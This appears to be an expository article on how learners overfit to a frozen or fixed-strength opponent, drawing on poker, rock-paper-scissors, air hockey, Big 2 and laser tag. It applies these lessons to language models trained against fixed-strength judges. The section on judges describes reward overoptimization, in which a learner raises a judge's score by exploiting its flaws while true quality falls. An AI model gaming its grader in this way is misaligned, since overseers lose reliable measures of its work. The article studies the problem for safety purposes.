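# Overfitting to a Fixed Opponent, and What It Implies for Overseers of Fixed Strength

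## Best responses, exploitability and self-play

A machine learning system overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general pattern behind them. A program that trains against a fixed opponent can overfit to that opponent in the same way. It tends to learn to exploit that opponent's mistakes, and may then lose to other players whom that opponent beats. This matters for AI safety because developers train language models in a similar way. The model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. The judge may be a person, another model or a checking program, and its ability often stays fixed while the model improves.

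A *policy* is the rule by which a player chooses what to do. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and it may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in ten. A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player wins the other loses. We write u₁(s₁, s₂) for the average payoff to player 1 when player 1 uses policy s₁ and player 2 uses policy s₂. A *best response* to s₂ is a policy s₁ that maximizes this payoff.

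Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give player 1 the same average payoff, v₁, called the *value of the game*. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states that in any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns on average at least the value of the game against any opponent.

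Most policies carry no such guarantee, and *exploitability* measures how far they fall short of it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, a paper on computer poker, define it as

ex(s₁) = max over s₂ of (v₁ − u₁(s₁, s₂)).

The exploitability of a policy s₁ is how far its payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent uses the policy s₂ that, of all possible opponent policies, gives s₁ its lowest payoff. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability doesn't depend on any particular opponent, because it is defined by the worst case over all of them.

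### A worked example

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. In their programming tutorial *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Neller and Lanctot (2013) set a learner against an opponent that picks its move at random each round, with fixed probabilities of 40% for rock, 30% for paper and 30% for scissors.

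Paper beats this opponent's rock 40% of the time and loses to its scissors 30% of the time, so always playing paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 a round. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A learner that mixes the three gestures earns a weighted average of these numbers, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Always playing paper is therefore the best response. (The same argument shows why some policy without any randomness is always among the best responses to a known opponent, a fact that Neller and Lanctot point out to their readers.)

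| Policy | Average payoff against the 40/30/30 opponent | Worst average payoff against anyone | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1, against paper | 1 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | −1, against scissors | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | −1, against rock | 1 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 40/30/30 opponent itself | 0 | −0.1, against paper | 0.1 |

The policy that best exploits the opponent's small flaw gains 0.1 points a round and is itself as exploitable as a policy in this game can be. A learner that moved from the equal mixture to always playing paper would see its score rise from 0 to 0.1, but the score would not show that its exploitability had risen from 0 to 1.

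A learner could compromise by playing the equal mixture in most rounds and paper in the rest, which would win less but also risk less than always playing paper. The "restricted Nash response" of Johanson and colleagues computes such compromises for poker.

### What freezing the opponent does

*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way to train a policy by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be zero until the end of a game. The training algorithm tries to maximize the expected total reward by making actions that led to high reward more probable, over many thousands or millions of episodes. The standard theory assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, so the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each outcome.

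An opponent that is itself learning breaks this assumption, because an action that worked earlier may fail later. Freezing the opponent restores the assumption. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that once the other players are fixed, finding a best response becomes a single-agent problem to which any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied. The opponent's moves become part of the environment, like dice or a deck of cards. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) applies this reduction to attacks on game-playing programs. The attacker holds one trained program, the *victim*, fixed and trains an *adversarial policy* solely to beat it.

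The learner now maximizes u₁(s₁, s₂) for a single s₂, which guarantees nothing about its payoff against any other opponent. In the table, always playing rock and playing the equal mixture both earn 0 against the 40/30/30 opponent, so they are equally good for an algorithm that trains only on that opponent. But always playing rock loses every round to a player who answers with paper, while the equal mixture doesn't lose on average to any opponent.

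In some games this narrowness would do no harm. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every player v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). A fixed opponent's rating is then a constant, so whoever does best against one opponent does best against all. Even so, a learner can stop improving against a fixed opponent, though this is less harmful than learning the wrong thing. Chess ratings model the probability of winning as an S-shaped curve in the rating difference, and that curve goes flat once one side is much stronger. A learner that already wins nearly every game therefore gets almost no signal about how to improve.

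### Cycles and self-play

Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The frozen opponent above is part of such a cycle. Always-paper beats it by 0.1 a round, it beats always-scissors by 0.1 a round, and always-scissors beats always-paper every time. Non-transitivity allows a learner to beat its training opponent and then lose to a player whom that opponent beats.

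Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between parametrized agents (neural networks, say) splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. The size of the cyclic part in games people actually play is an empirical question. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that these games are shaped like a spinning top, with a long axis of skill and cycles that are widest at middling skill and narrow toward the highest skill. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but the proof builds this cycle out of weak strategies that use their early moves to signal to each other, and no human would play them.

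Evidence from real training is more modest. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that three successive versions of a program that had taught itself xiangqi (Chinese chess) formed a cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% around the loop. Each pair played at least 100 games. If they played close to 100, the 54% could arise by chance between evenly matched programs, so the cycle is only suggestive. Their analysis of over 10,000 games between humans fits the spinning top, since cycling was greatest at middling ratings.

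The obvious remedy for a frozen opponent is to let it improve too. In *self-play*, a policy trains against current or past copies of itself, so the opposition gets harder as the learner gets better. This has worked very well in chess and Go. But the simplest version, which always trains against the latest copy, assumes that beating that copy means beating all the earlier ones as well, as Balduzzi and colleagues spell out. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that starts with rock will learn paper to beat it, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, so it makes no overall progress even though each strategy beats the one before.

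The difficulty remains even when learners change their policies in small steps. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that when two learners using any of a broad family of gradual learning rules play a zero-sum game, they almost always return repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to where they started. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) explains that with plain gradient learning, the current policy circles the equilibrium while the average over time converges to it. But people who train neural networks normally keep the last network rather than an average.

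The learner in Neller and Lanctot's tutorial keeps a running total, for each gesture, of how much better it would have done by playing that gesture. It then plays the gestures with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Against the frozen 40/30/30 opponent, its average policy approaches the best response, which is to play paper every time. If the opponent also learns by this rule instead of staying frozen, both players' average policies approach the equal mixture.

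Several methods put the averaging into the training itself. In *fictitious play*, the learner computes a best response to the average of all its predecessors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reinforcement learning version that draws the opponent at random from all past copies. The league that trained a StarCraft II program is a more elaborate method of the same kind. It is unclear how much of this is necessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, agree that naive self-play can end in maximally exploitable policies. But over more than 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, the methods designed to avoid this failed to outperform general-purpose reinforcement learning in self-play. The general-purpose algorithms needed careful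 tuning, and they include a bonus for keeping play random, which works against cycling. Such a bonus helps less against a frozen opponent. The learner would play a little rock and scissors but still favour paper, because the opponent would never adapt to punish it.

Rudolph and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly because their games were small enough. In Go or xiangqi nobody can search through every possible opponent, so researchers train one adversary and report how well it does. Li and colleagues did this for their own program, JiangJun, and for a standard self-play program. The trained adversary won 8.41% of its games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the other program. Such figures are lower bounds on exploitability. A strong result for the adversary proves that a weakness exists, but a poor result may only mean that the adversary wasn't trained well enough to find one.

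### Judges, frozen and of fixed strength

Developers train language models with the same reinforcement learning methods. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, a *judge* scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some judges are reward models, networks trained to predict what people will prefer; others are language models with grading instructions, human evaluators, or programs that run tests or check proofs. The score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality the score is supposed to measure, and the training algorithm has no access to it. *Overoptimization* occurs when further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Unlike an opponent, a judge has nothing to win, but a learner facing an unchanging judge has the same kind of problem as one facing the 40/30/30 player, because both must maximize a score that one fixed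 thing produces.

A judge or opponent can be "unchanging" in two senses. It is *frozen* if it does not change at all while the learner trains, and of *fixed strength* if it may change but does not become more capable as the learner does. Every frozen judge is also of fixed strength. A reward model that engineers retrain every week on fresh ratings from the same group of people could be of fixed strength without being frozen, and so could a panel of evaluators whose members rotate. A frozen opponent can still play randomly, as the 40/30/30 opponent does in every round.

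Rock-paper-scissors shows why the difference matters. Suppose the opponent still plays its favourite gesture 40% of the time, but the favourite moves from rock to paper to scissors, with equal time on each. Its exploitability is always 0.1, so it is no stronger than before. Always playing paper now earns +0.1, then 0, then −0.1, so a learner that has memorized only the preference for rock averages zero. A learner that notices each change quickly enough still earns 0.1 throughout. Variation without added strength therefore protects only against learners that cannot keep up with it.

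"Overfitting" also has two meanings, and the evidence from games includes both. Lanctot and colleagues use the word for policies that "overfit to the other agents' policies" and then do badly with partners or opponents they did not train with. Always playing paper is an example. A simple test is to play the policy against new opponents and count the results.

The word can also refer to winning by means that are not good play. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to beat a chosen set of opponents may produce a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. For example, a chess program that has learned very little chess could win because a bizarre opening makes its opponent's software run out of time. The two failures often occur together, but they can occur separately. If many other programs shared the timing fault, the trick would still work against opponents the learner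 had never met, and the learner would rank highly in a tournament among them. Detecting the problem would then require a standard of good chess other than game results.

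## Poker: counter-strategies computed against one program

In 2007, Johanson and colleagues computed a counter-strategy to each of seven existing poker programs, then played each counter-strategy against all seven programs.

Their game was heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players ("heads-up") and fixed bet sizes ("limit"). Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (match it and add a fixed amount). If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their private cards and the shared cards wins the pot.

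Results are in *millibets per hand* (mb/h), where a millibet is a thousandth of the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h, because the compulsory opening bets average three quarters of that bet. Differences between good programs are much smaller, so luck can decide even a long match. A player who is stronger by 10 mb/h needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

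### How the counter-strategies work

The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for an exact best response at the time. The 2007 calculations therefore used an *abstraction*, a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. It sorts hands into five groups by strength at each stage, which leaves about 6.45 × 10⁹ states. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, later presented a way to compute a best response in the full game without searching the whole tree.

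The method, *frequentist best response*, starts with a record of about 5 million hands played by the target program, with everyone's cards visible. For each decision in the record, the method finds the matching situation in the simplified game and counts how often the target folded, called or raised. If the target called 700 times and raised 300 times in some situation, the model of the target calls there with probability 0.7. Where there are no observations, the model always calls. A standard algorithm then computes the exact best response to this model within the simplified game.

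The choice of opponent for the recorded hands turned out to matter a great deal. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, the master's thesis behind much of this work, found that even a large record of a program called PsOpti4 playing itself was useless. PsOpti4 plans for at most three bets in a round, so games against itself never reveal how it handles a fourth. The researchers used a trivial opponent that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability, which drags the target into many more situations. (The thesis puts the record at 1 million hands for the same results.)

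### What happened against other programs

PsOpti4 and its weaker successor PsOpti6 together won a 2006 computer poker competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were newer programs that approximated a Nash equilibrium. A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitive play and had large weaknesses. CFR5 was an approximate equilibrium computed in the same simplified game as the counter-strategies. The numbers below are average winnings in mb/h for the strategy named at the left.

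| Strategy | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter to PsOpti4 | **137** | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 |
| Counter to PsOpti6 | −79 | **330** | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 |
| Counter to A60 | −442 | −499 | **2170** | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 |
| Counter to A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | **1048** | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 |
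| Counter to S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | **106** | 91 | −32 | −87 |
| Counter to S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | **118** | −46 | −109 |
| Counter to S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | **33** | −41 |
| CFR5 | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 |

Every counter-strategy beats its own target, but together they lose 42 of the other 49 pairings. The counter to PsOpti4 wins 137 mb/h from it and loses to all seven other programs. The most anyone had previously won from PsOpti4 was 75 mb/h. The counter to A60 wins 2170 mb/h from its target and also loses to all the others. Against A80, it does almost as badly as a player who folds every hand. CFR5 loses to none of the programs, but it wins only 93 mb/h from A60, about 4% of what the counter to A60 wins.

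The strategy that beats A60 by an enormous margin does much worse than A60 against CFR5, a sound opponent. It loses 620 mb/h to CFR5, while A60 loses 93.

A strategy computed to beat one program can lose to a program that its target beats. In Johanson's thesis, S2298 beats PsOpti4 by 28 mb/h, while the counter to S2298 beats S2298 by 33 and loses to PsOpti4 by 39. All three margins are larger than the measurement error, which is about 20 mb/h for matches involving PsOpti4 and 2 for the rest. S2298's win over PsOpti4 is needed to show the cycle, because without it PsOpti4 might simply be better than S2298.

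A counter-strategy can also beat a program closely related to its target. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm in the same simplified game, and differ only in how long the algorithm ran. The counter to S1399 wins 75 mb/h from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 that S1239's own counter wins. The counter to S1239 wins 91 from S1399, compared with 118 for S1399's own counter. The two programs evidently share weaknesses. But counters do not always work against related programs. The counter to PsOpti4 loses to PsOpti6, and the counter to PsOpti6 loses to PsOpti4. The same is true of A60 and A80.

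All these counter-strategies were calculated, whereas the learners that matter for AI safety are neural networks trained by trial and error. The calculation finds the exact best response to the model, and it does not favour sound play where the model would never punish unsound play. A network improves in small steps from its starting point, and what it learns in common situations affects its behaviour in rare ones. It may stop far short of the best response and be less brittle as a result. The poker table shows what happens when a strategy is fully maximized against one opponent, but not how far a trained network would go in that direction.

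Some of the losses may also come from the method itself, which assumed that the opponent would always call wherever the record had a gap. Real opponents don't always call. CFR5 is also an imperfect standard of sound play. It was within 3.4 mb/h of unexploitable in the simplified game, but the full game gives an opponent more ways to attack. *DeepStack (2017)* reports that competition programs built on abstractions for no-limit poker, where players choose their bet sizes, were four times more exploitable than folding every hand.

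### The restricted Nash response

A player with a decent but imperfect model of an opponent would like to exploit it without becoming so vulnerable. Suppose a new version of a familiar program will probably play 75% of hands as the old version did, and nobody knows what it will do in the rest. Johanson and colleagues turn this situation into a modified game:

1. Before each hand, a biased coin lands heads with probability p, here 0.75. The opponent sees the coin and the player does not.
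2. On heads, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand.
3. On tails, the opponent may play any way it likes.
4. An algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. The player's half of it is the *restricted Nash response*.

Because the game is zero-sum, an opponent free to choose will pick whatever is worst for the player. If s_fix is the model and s₁ the player's policy, the player is therefore maximizing

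p · u₁(s₁, s_fix) + (1 − p) · (v₁ − ex(s₁)).

The expression rewards winnings against the model and penalizes exploitability, and p sets the balance between them. Setting p = 1 removes the penalty and gives an ordinary best response, while p = 0 leaves only the penalty and gives an equilibrium policy.

A policy is *ε-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε, and an *ε-safe best response* earns the most against the model among all ε-safe policies. Johanson and colleagues prove that for every p above 0, a restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε. When p is below 1, that ε can be the response's own exploitability. This follows from the formula, because a policy that was no more exploitable and won more from the model would score higher than the restricted Nash response, which already has the maximum score. Earlier researchers could compute ε-safe best responses only for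 rock-paper-scissors.

That game also shows why a restricted Nash response does better than switching at random between a safe policy and an exploitive one. Against the 40/30/30 opponent, the restricted Nash response is the equal mixture until p reaches 5/6. Between 5/6 and 20/21 it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Above 20/21 it always plays paper. The paper-and-rock policy earns 0.067 points a round, two thirds of the maximum gain, and is a third as exploitable as always playing paper. A player who switched at random between the equal mixture and paper, with the same exploitability, would earn only 0.033. Playing some rock helps because rock beats scissors, which beats paper.

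In poker the trade-off has the same concave shape. Starting from the full best response, giving up a small part of the winnings greatly reduces exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives exact figures for Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against one opponent that called too often, a restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability.

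For Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each target so that each restricted response was exploitable by about 100 mb/h in the simplified game. They then repeated the tournament.

| Target | Best response: win against target | Best response: worst result against others | Restricted response: win against target | Restricted response: worst result against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
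| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 |
| A60 | 2170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 1048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 |

The restricted responses lose 12 of the 49 pairings with programs other than their targets, seven of them to CFR5, and never by more than 45 mb/h. They sacrifice large winnings only against A60 and A80, whose weaknesses are so large that a cautious strategy must forgo most of the possible gain. Against the S programs, they sacrifice almost nothing.

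The researchers also played two teams against BluffBot and Monash, programs from other developers that had not been used in the calculations. One team had four best responses and the other had four restricted responses, and an algorithm chose which member played each hand based on the results so far. The best-response team did poorly. The restricted team won more than a near-equilibrium program did, so BluffBot and Monash had some of the weaknesses that the restricted responses were built to exploit.

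*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games (2016)* argues that planning for an opponent who might play the worst possible counter to one's own strategy is too conservative, because if the model of the opponent is nearly right, a full best response will do only slightly worse than expected. This is true for small enough errors, and the results for S1239 and S1399 fit it. But it is hard to know beforehand whether an error is small. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 are also related, yet a counter-strategy that won 330 mb/h against one lost 79 mb/h against the other.

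### Later attempts to exploit weak play safely

A restricted Nash response can still overfit, because it gives the opponent model the same weight, p, everywhere. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) demonstrates this with a model of Orange, an aggressive but fairly sound poker program. As p increased, the responses won more from the model and eventually less from Orange itself. Past some point, the extra winnings came from errors in the model. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting Orange.

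Their remedy, the *data-biased response*, gives each decision point its own probability that the opponent follows the model. In one version this probability is zero at points with no observations, where the player assumes a worst-case opponent instead. It rises with each observation and levels off after ten. These responses did not overfit even at the highest confidence setting, and they remained usable with only 100 observed games. Another version also distrusted the model at unobserved points but trusted it fully after a single observation. It still overfitted, so the problem cannot have come only from the guess that an opponent always calls.

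Li and Huang's program looks for habits that differ from equilibrium play by a statistically reliable amount and computes a restricted response to them. Before using this strategy, it calculates the strategy's exact exploitability and discards it if the figure exceeds a set budget. A mistaken model of the opponent may therefore reduce winnings, but expected losses stay within the budget. In Leduc hold'em, every strategy stayed within a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, while a coin flip between equilibrium play and the best response to the same kind of model reached an exploitability of 2.04. This caution makes the program slow to act. Against opponents whose flaws were slight and spread over many decisions, it found enough evidence to exploit only 1 of 12 in 800 hands, and 7 of 12 in 5,000.

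Counterintuitively, the most exploitable strategy they compared was the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium. Against such an opponent, many actions are almost equally good, and a best response always picks the same one in each near-tie, which a new opponent can exploit. In the Texas hold'em table, however, the counters to the near-equilibrium S programs have some of the smallest losses. The two findings are compatible because the table covers only a few opponents, which may not include the one that would beat these counters by the most.

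Exact checks of this kind need a small game. In large games, programs look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of what follows. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2024) adapted both the best response and the restricted Nash response to this kind of search. In no-limit hold'em, the adapted best response won 1.774 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet) from SlumBot, a public benchmark program. An earlier method based on reinforcement learning had won 1.259. In Leduc hold'em, the adapted restricted Nash response achieved over half the possible gain while remaining almost unexploitable.

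Both versions assume sensible play beyond the search horizon, so they miss mistakes that lie further ahead. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, imagine an opponent who always resigns a few moves after being told "please let me win". A search that stops before the resignation would never find this trick. Their method also uses the opponent model beyond the horizon, and it more than doubled winnings against opponents whose mistakes came late.

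*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a neural network that learns to exploit its opponents instead of calculating a response to them. The researchers trained it against a pool of its own past versions and simple weak players, and let it read the previous hands of each match. In Leduc hold'em, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the eight weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When the researchers hid the previous hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half came from adapting to the particular opponent.

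The equal scores make the transfer look slightly better than it was, because the new players were weaker. An exact best response would have won an average of 1.53 from the familiar players and 1.92 from the new ones, so AlphaExploitem won about 72% of the possible gains against the first group and 60% against the second. None of the familiar players adapted their play, and the network did not face a trained adversary. Murgoci and colleagues tested its soundness against an equilibrium policy, and it nearly broke even. This is weak evidence of safety because an equilibrium policy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a player who always chooses paper breaks even on average against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability.

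## Air hockey, Big 2 and laser tag: one opponent, a learning partner or a pool

Each poker counter-strategy was computed against a single frozen opponent. The counter-strategies could have lost to other programs because that opponent was frozen or because it was the only one. Small games help separate these explanations because researchers can train the same learner against one frozen opponent, many frozen opponents, or a partner that is also learning, while keeping everything else the same. The learners are trained neural networks, unlike the poker strategies, which were calculated.

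### One frozen opponent or many

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which simulated robot arms played 15-minute matches of air hockey. The organizers gave every team a baseline player, built from standard planning and optimization methods, to practise against.

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained two agents with the same algorithm and settings. One agent played only the baseline. The other faced a frozen opponent picked at random for each episode from a pool of up to 25. The pool initially included the baseline and gained a new copy of the learner every 1,000 episodes.

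The agent trained only against the baseline beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, while the pool-trained agent beat the baseline by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the pool-trained agent won by an average of 14.3 to 0.7.

No single rating of skill fits these scores, although they don't form a cycle, since the baseline loses to both agents. If each winning margin were the difference between two ratings, as in the transitive games that Balduzzi and colleagues define, the specialist would be rated 14.4 points above the baseline and the pool-trained agent 5.9 points above it. The specialist should then beat the pool-trained agent by 8.5 points, but it lost by 13.6.

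Every opponent in this experiment was frozen, so freezing alone cannot explain the specialist's failure. The pool was more varied, and its newer members were probably stronger, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It also compares only one training run of each kind, and Orsula calls the results preliminary. In the competition, Orsula entered a program that switched between three pool-trained agents according to the score. It finished second of seven teams, with 21 points to the winner's 33. This is some independent evidence that the pool-trained agents could cope with unfamiliar opponents, but nobody entered the specialist for comparison.

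*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes agents trained to play a video game in which fighters try to knock each other off a platform. Agents that trained against the game's built-in computer player could beat its hardest setting within a day, but they were too weak to trouble even low-level competitive players. Those using one learning algorithm consistently found a trick in which they stood at the edge of the platform, took the first of two attacks, and let the computer player fall to its death when the second attack missed. Those using another algorithm learned ordinary attacks and counterattacks from the same opponent, but they were also weak against people.

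The researchers then trained an agent against old copies of itself for two weeks. It knocked out each of ten ranked professionals more often than they knocked it out. But one player discovered that crouching at the edge of the stage made the agent stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the agent had never encountered this behaviour because all its opponents were versions of itself. They next trained six networks against each other, each playing a different character. These did not have the weakness, and later networks trained against the six did not learn any similar trick to beat them.

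### When self-play does better against the scripted opponent

Training against a single opponent should at least give the best results against that opponent. In a study of Big 2, it did not. Big 2 is a card game for four players, who start with 13 cards each and race to get rid of them. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared three kinds of opposition, each for 320,000 games:

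- In *current self-play*, the latest policy played all four seats.
- In *checkpoint self-play*, the other seats went to the latest policy or to one of up to 20 saved earlier versions.
- In *Smart-only* training, the other three seats went to Smart, a script with fixed rules for shedding cards while saving strong combinations.

Patwa did this with two learning algorithms. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each play, while Monte Carlo Q estimates the final score each play will lead to. The table shows how often the trained agents won against three copies of a scripted opponent. Random picks a legal play at random, and Greedy makes the weakest legal play. An agent exactly as good as its opponents would win 25% of the time.

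| Algorithm and training | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self-play | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, checkpoint self-play | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart-only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self-play | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoint self-play | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart-only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

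Current self-play came first in every comparison, including against Smart, so the agents trained only against Smart must not have learned a best response to it. Patwa hypothesizes that they saw too little of the game. Smart always makes the same play in the same situation, so it keeps steering games into situations that its rules favour. The learner then gets little practice in other situations and tries fewer kinds of play. Self-play provides well-matched opponents that keep exposing the learner's remaining mistakes.

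Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the self-play agents had roughly four times as many decisions to learn from. In current self-play, the algorithm learned from the decisions in all four seats, while in Smart-only training it learned from those in one. An experiment that equalized the number of decisions could separate the two explanations.

The differences are also fairly small. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so luck gives it a standard error of about 1 to 1.6 percentage points. PPO's 5.7-point advantage from self-play against Smart is larger than luck in the test games would readily explain, but Monte Carlo Q's 2.6-point advantage could easily be luck. Each agent also comes from a single training run. All the PPO agents in the table trained with a bonus for keeping play random. Without it, the self-play agent won only 37.1% of its games against Smart, so the bonus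 mattered about as much as the choice of opponent.

Compared with the air hockey specialist, the Smart-only agents look undertrained rather than overfitted. With PPO, the agent trained only against Smart did worse against every opponent, by 5.7 points against Smart itself, 6.2 against Random and 9.4 against Greedy. However, Random and Greedy are easy tests, and Patwa did not play the trained agents against each other, which is how Orsula revealed the specialist's overfitting.

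*JaxAHT* (2026), which presents software for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, reports a similar result in cooperative games. Some agents trained with varied partners scored higher with a given partner than agents trained with that partner alone. The researchers attribute this to skills that carry over between partners, which help because a single partner may be hard to learn from.

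### Laser tag and partners that learn together

If a frozen opponent is too narrow, an agent can instead train against one that keeps learning. Lanctot and colleagues tested this by training two agents together, each treating the other as part of its environment. In their game of laser tag, two players move around a grid and see only part of it. A player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, and the player who was hit returns to a starting position without losing points.

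The researchers repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the computer's random choices. Each run produced a player 1 and a player 2 that had learned together. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 and recorded the two players' combined score in a grid. The diagonal of the grid holds the pairs that learned together, and the other cells hold pairs from separate runs. If D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō the average off it, the proportional loss is

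R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

The researchers call this effect *joint-policy correlation*. On the smallest map, pairs that learned together averaged 30.44 and pairs from separate runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%.

| Game | Learned together | From separate runs | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
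| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(For the middle map, the average scores in the paper imply losses of about 61% and 13%, rather than the 62.5% and 8.2% it reports.)

On the largest map, two agents that had not trained together scored less than a third as much as two that had, even though all were trained in the same way. Both partners kept learning during training, so an agent can overfit to a learning partner too. The losses grew with the size of the map, as the players saw less of it at a time. They almost vanished in gathering, where the players collect apples, and in pathfinding, where each has to reach a destination. Neither game requires much coordination.

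These losses are low combined scores, not defeats. Being hit costs no points, so a low combined score means that the two players tagged each other less often in total. Agents that learned together may have settled into habits that brought them into each other's path, which a stranger would not share. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes such habits as arbitrary conventions, which work within the group that trained together and fail outside it. Researchers on cooperation now commonly measure these conventions with the plain difference D̄ − Ō.

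Strangers in the real world would also run different code, so changing only the seed may be too mild a test. Wolski and colleagues checked this with 11 versions of one training method in a cooperative game. Pairs from different versions averaged 4.85 points and pairs from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89, which is not a meaningful difference. But their method was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, so ordinary learners might be more sensitive to changes in the code.

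How much agents depend on their training partners varies widely between tasks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found that, in a game where two agents chase a third, ordinary learners scored much lower with new partners or a new target. A risk-averse version scored slightly lower in training, but its score barely dropped with unfamiliar agents, much like the restricted Nash response in poker.

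### Policy-space response oracles

The last column of the laser tag table comes from a method that trains each agent against a mixture of earlier policies. Lanctot and colleagues call the general algorithm *policy-space response oracles*. An "oracle" here is whatever procedure finds a best response, which in practice is reinforcement learning. The algorithm gives each player a small collection of policies, such as one that moves at random, and then repeats three steps:

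1. Play the policies in the collections against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in that player's collection.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, and add it to the collection.

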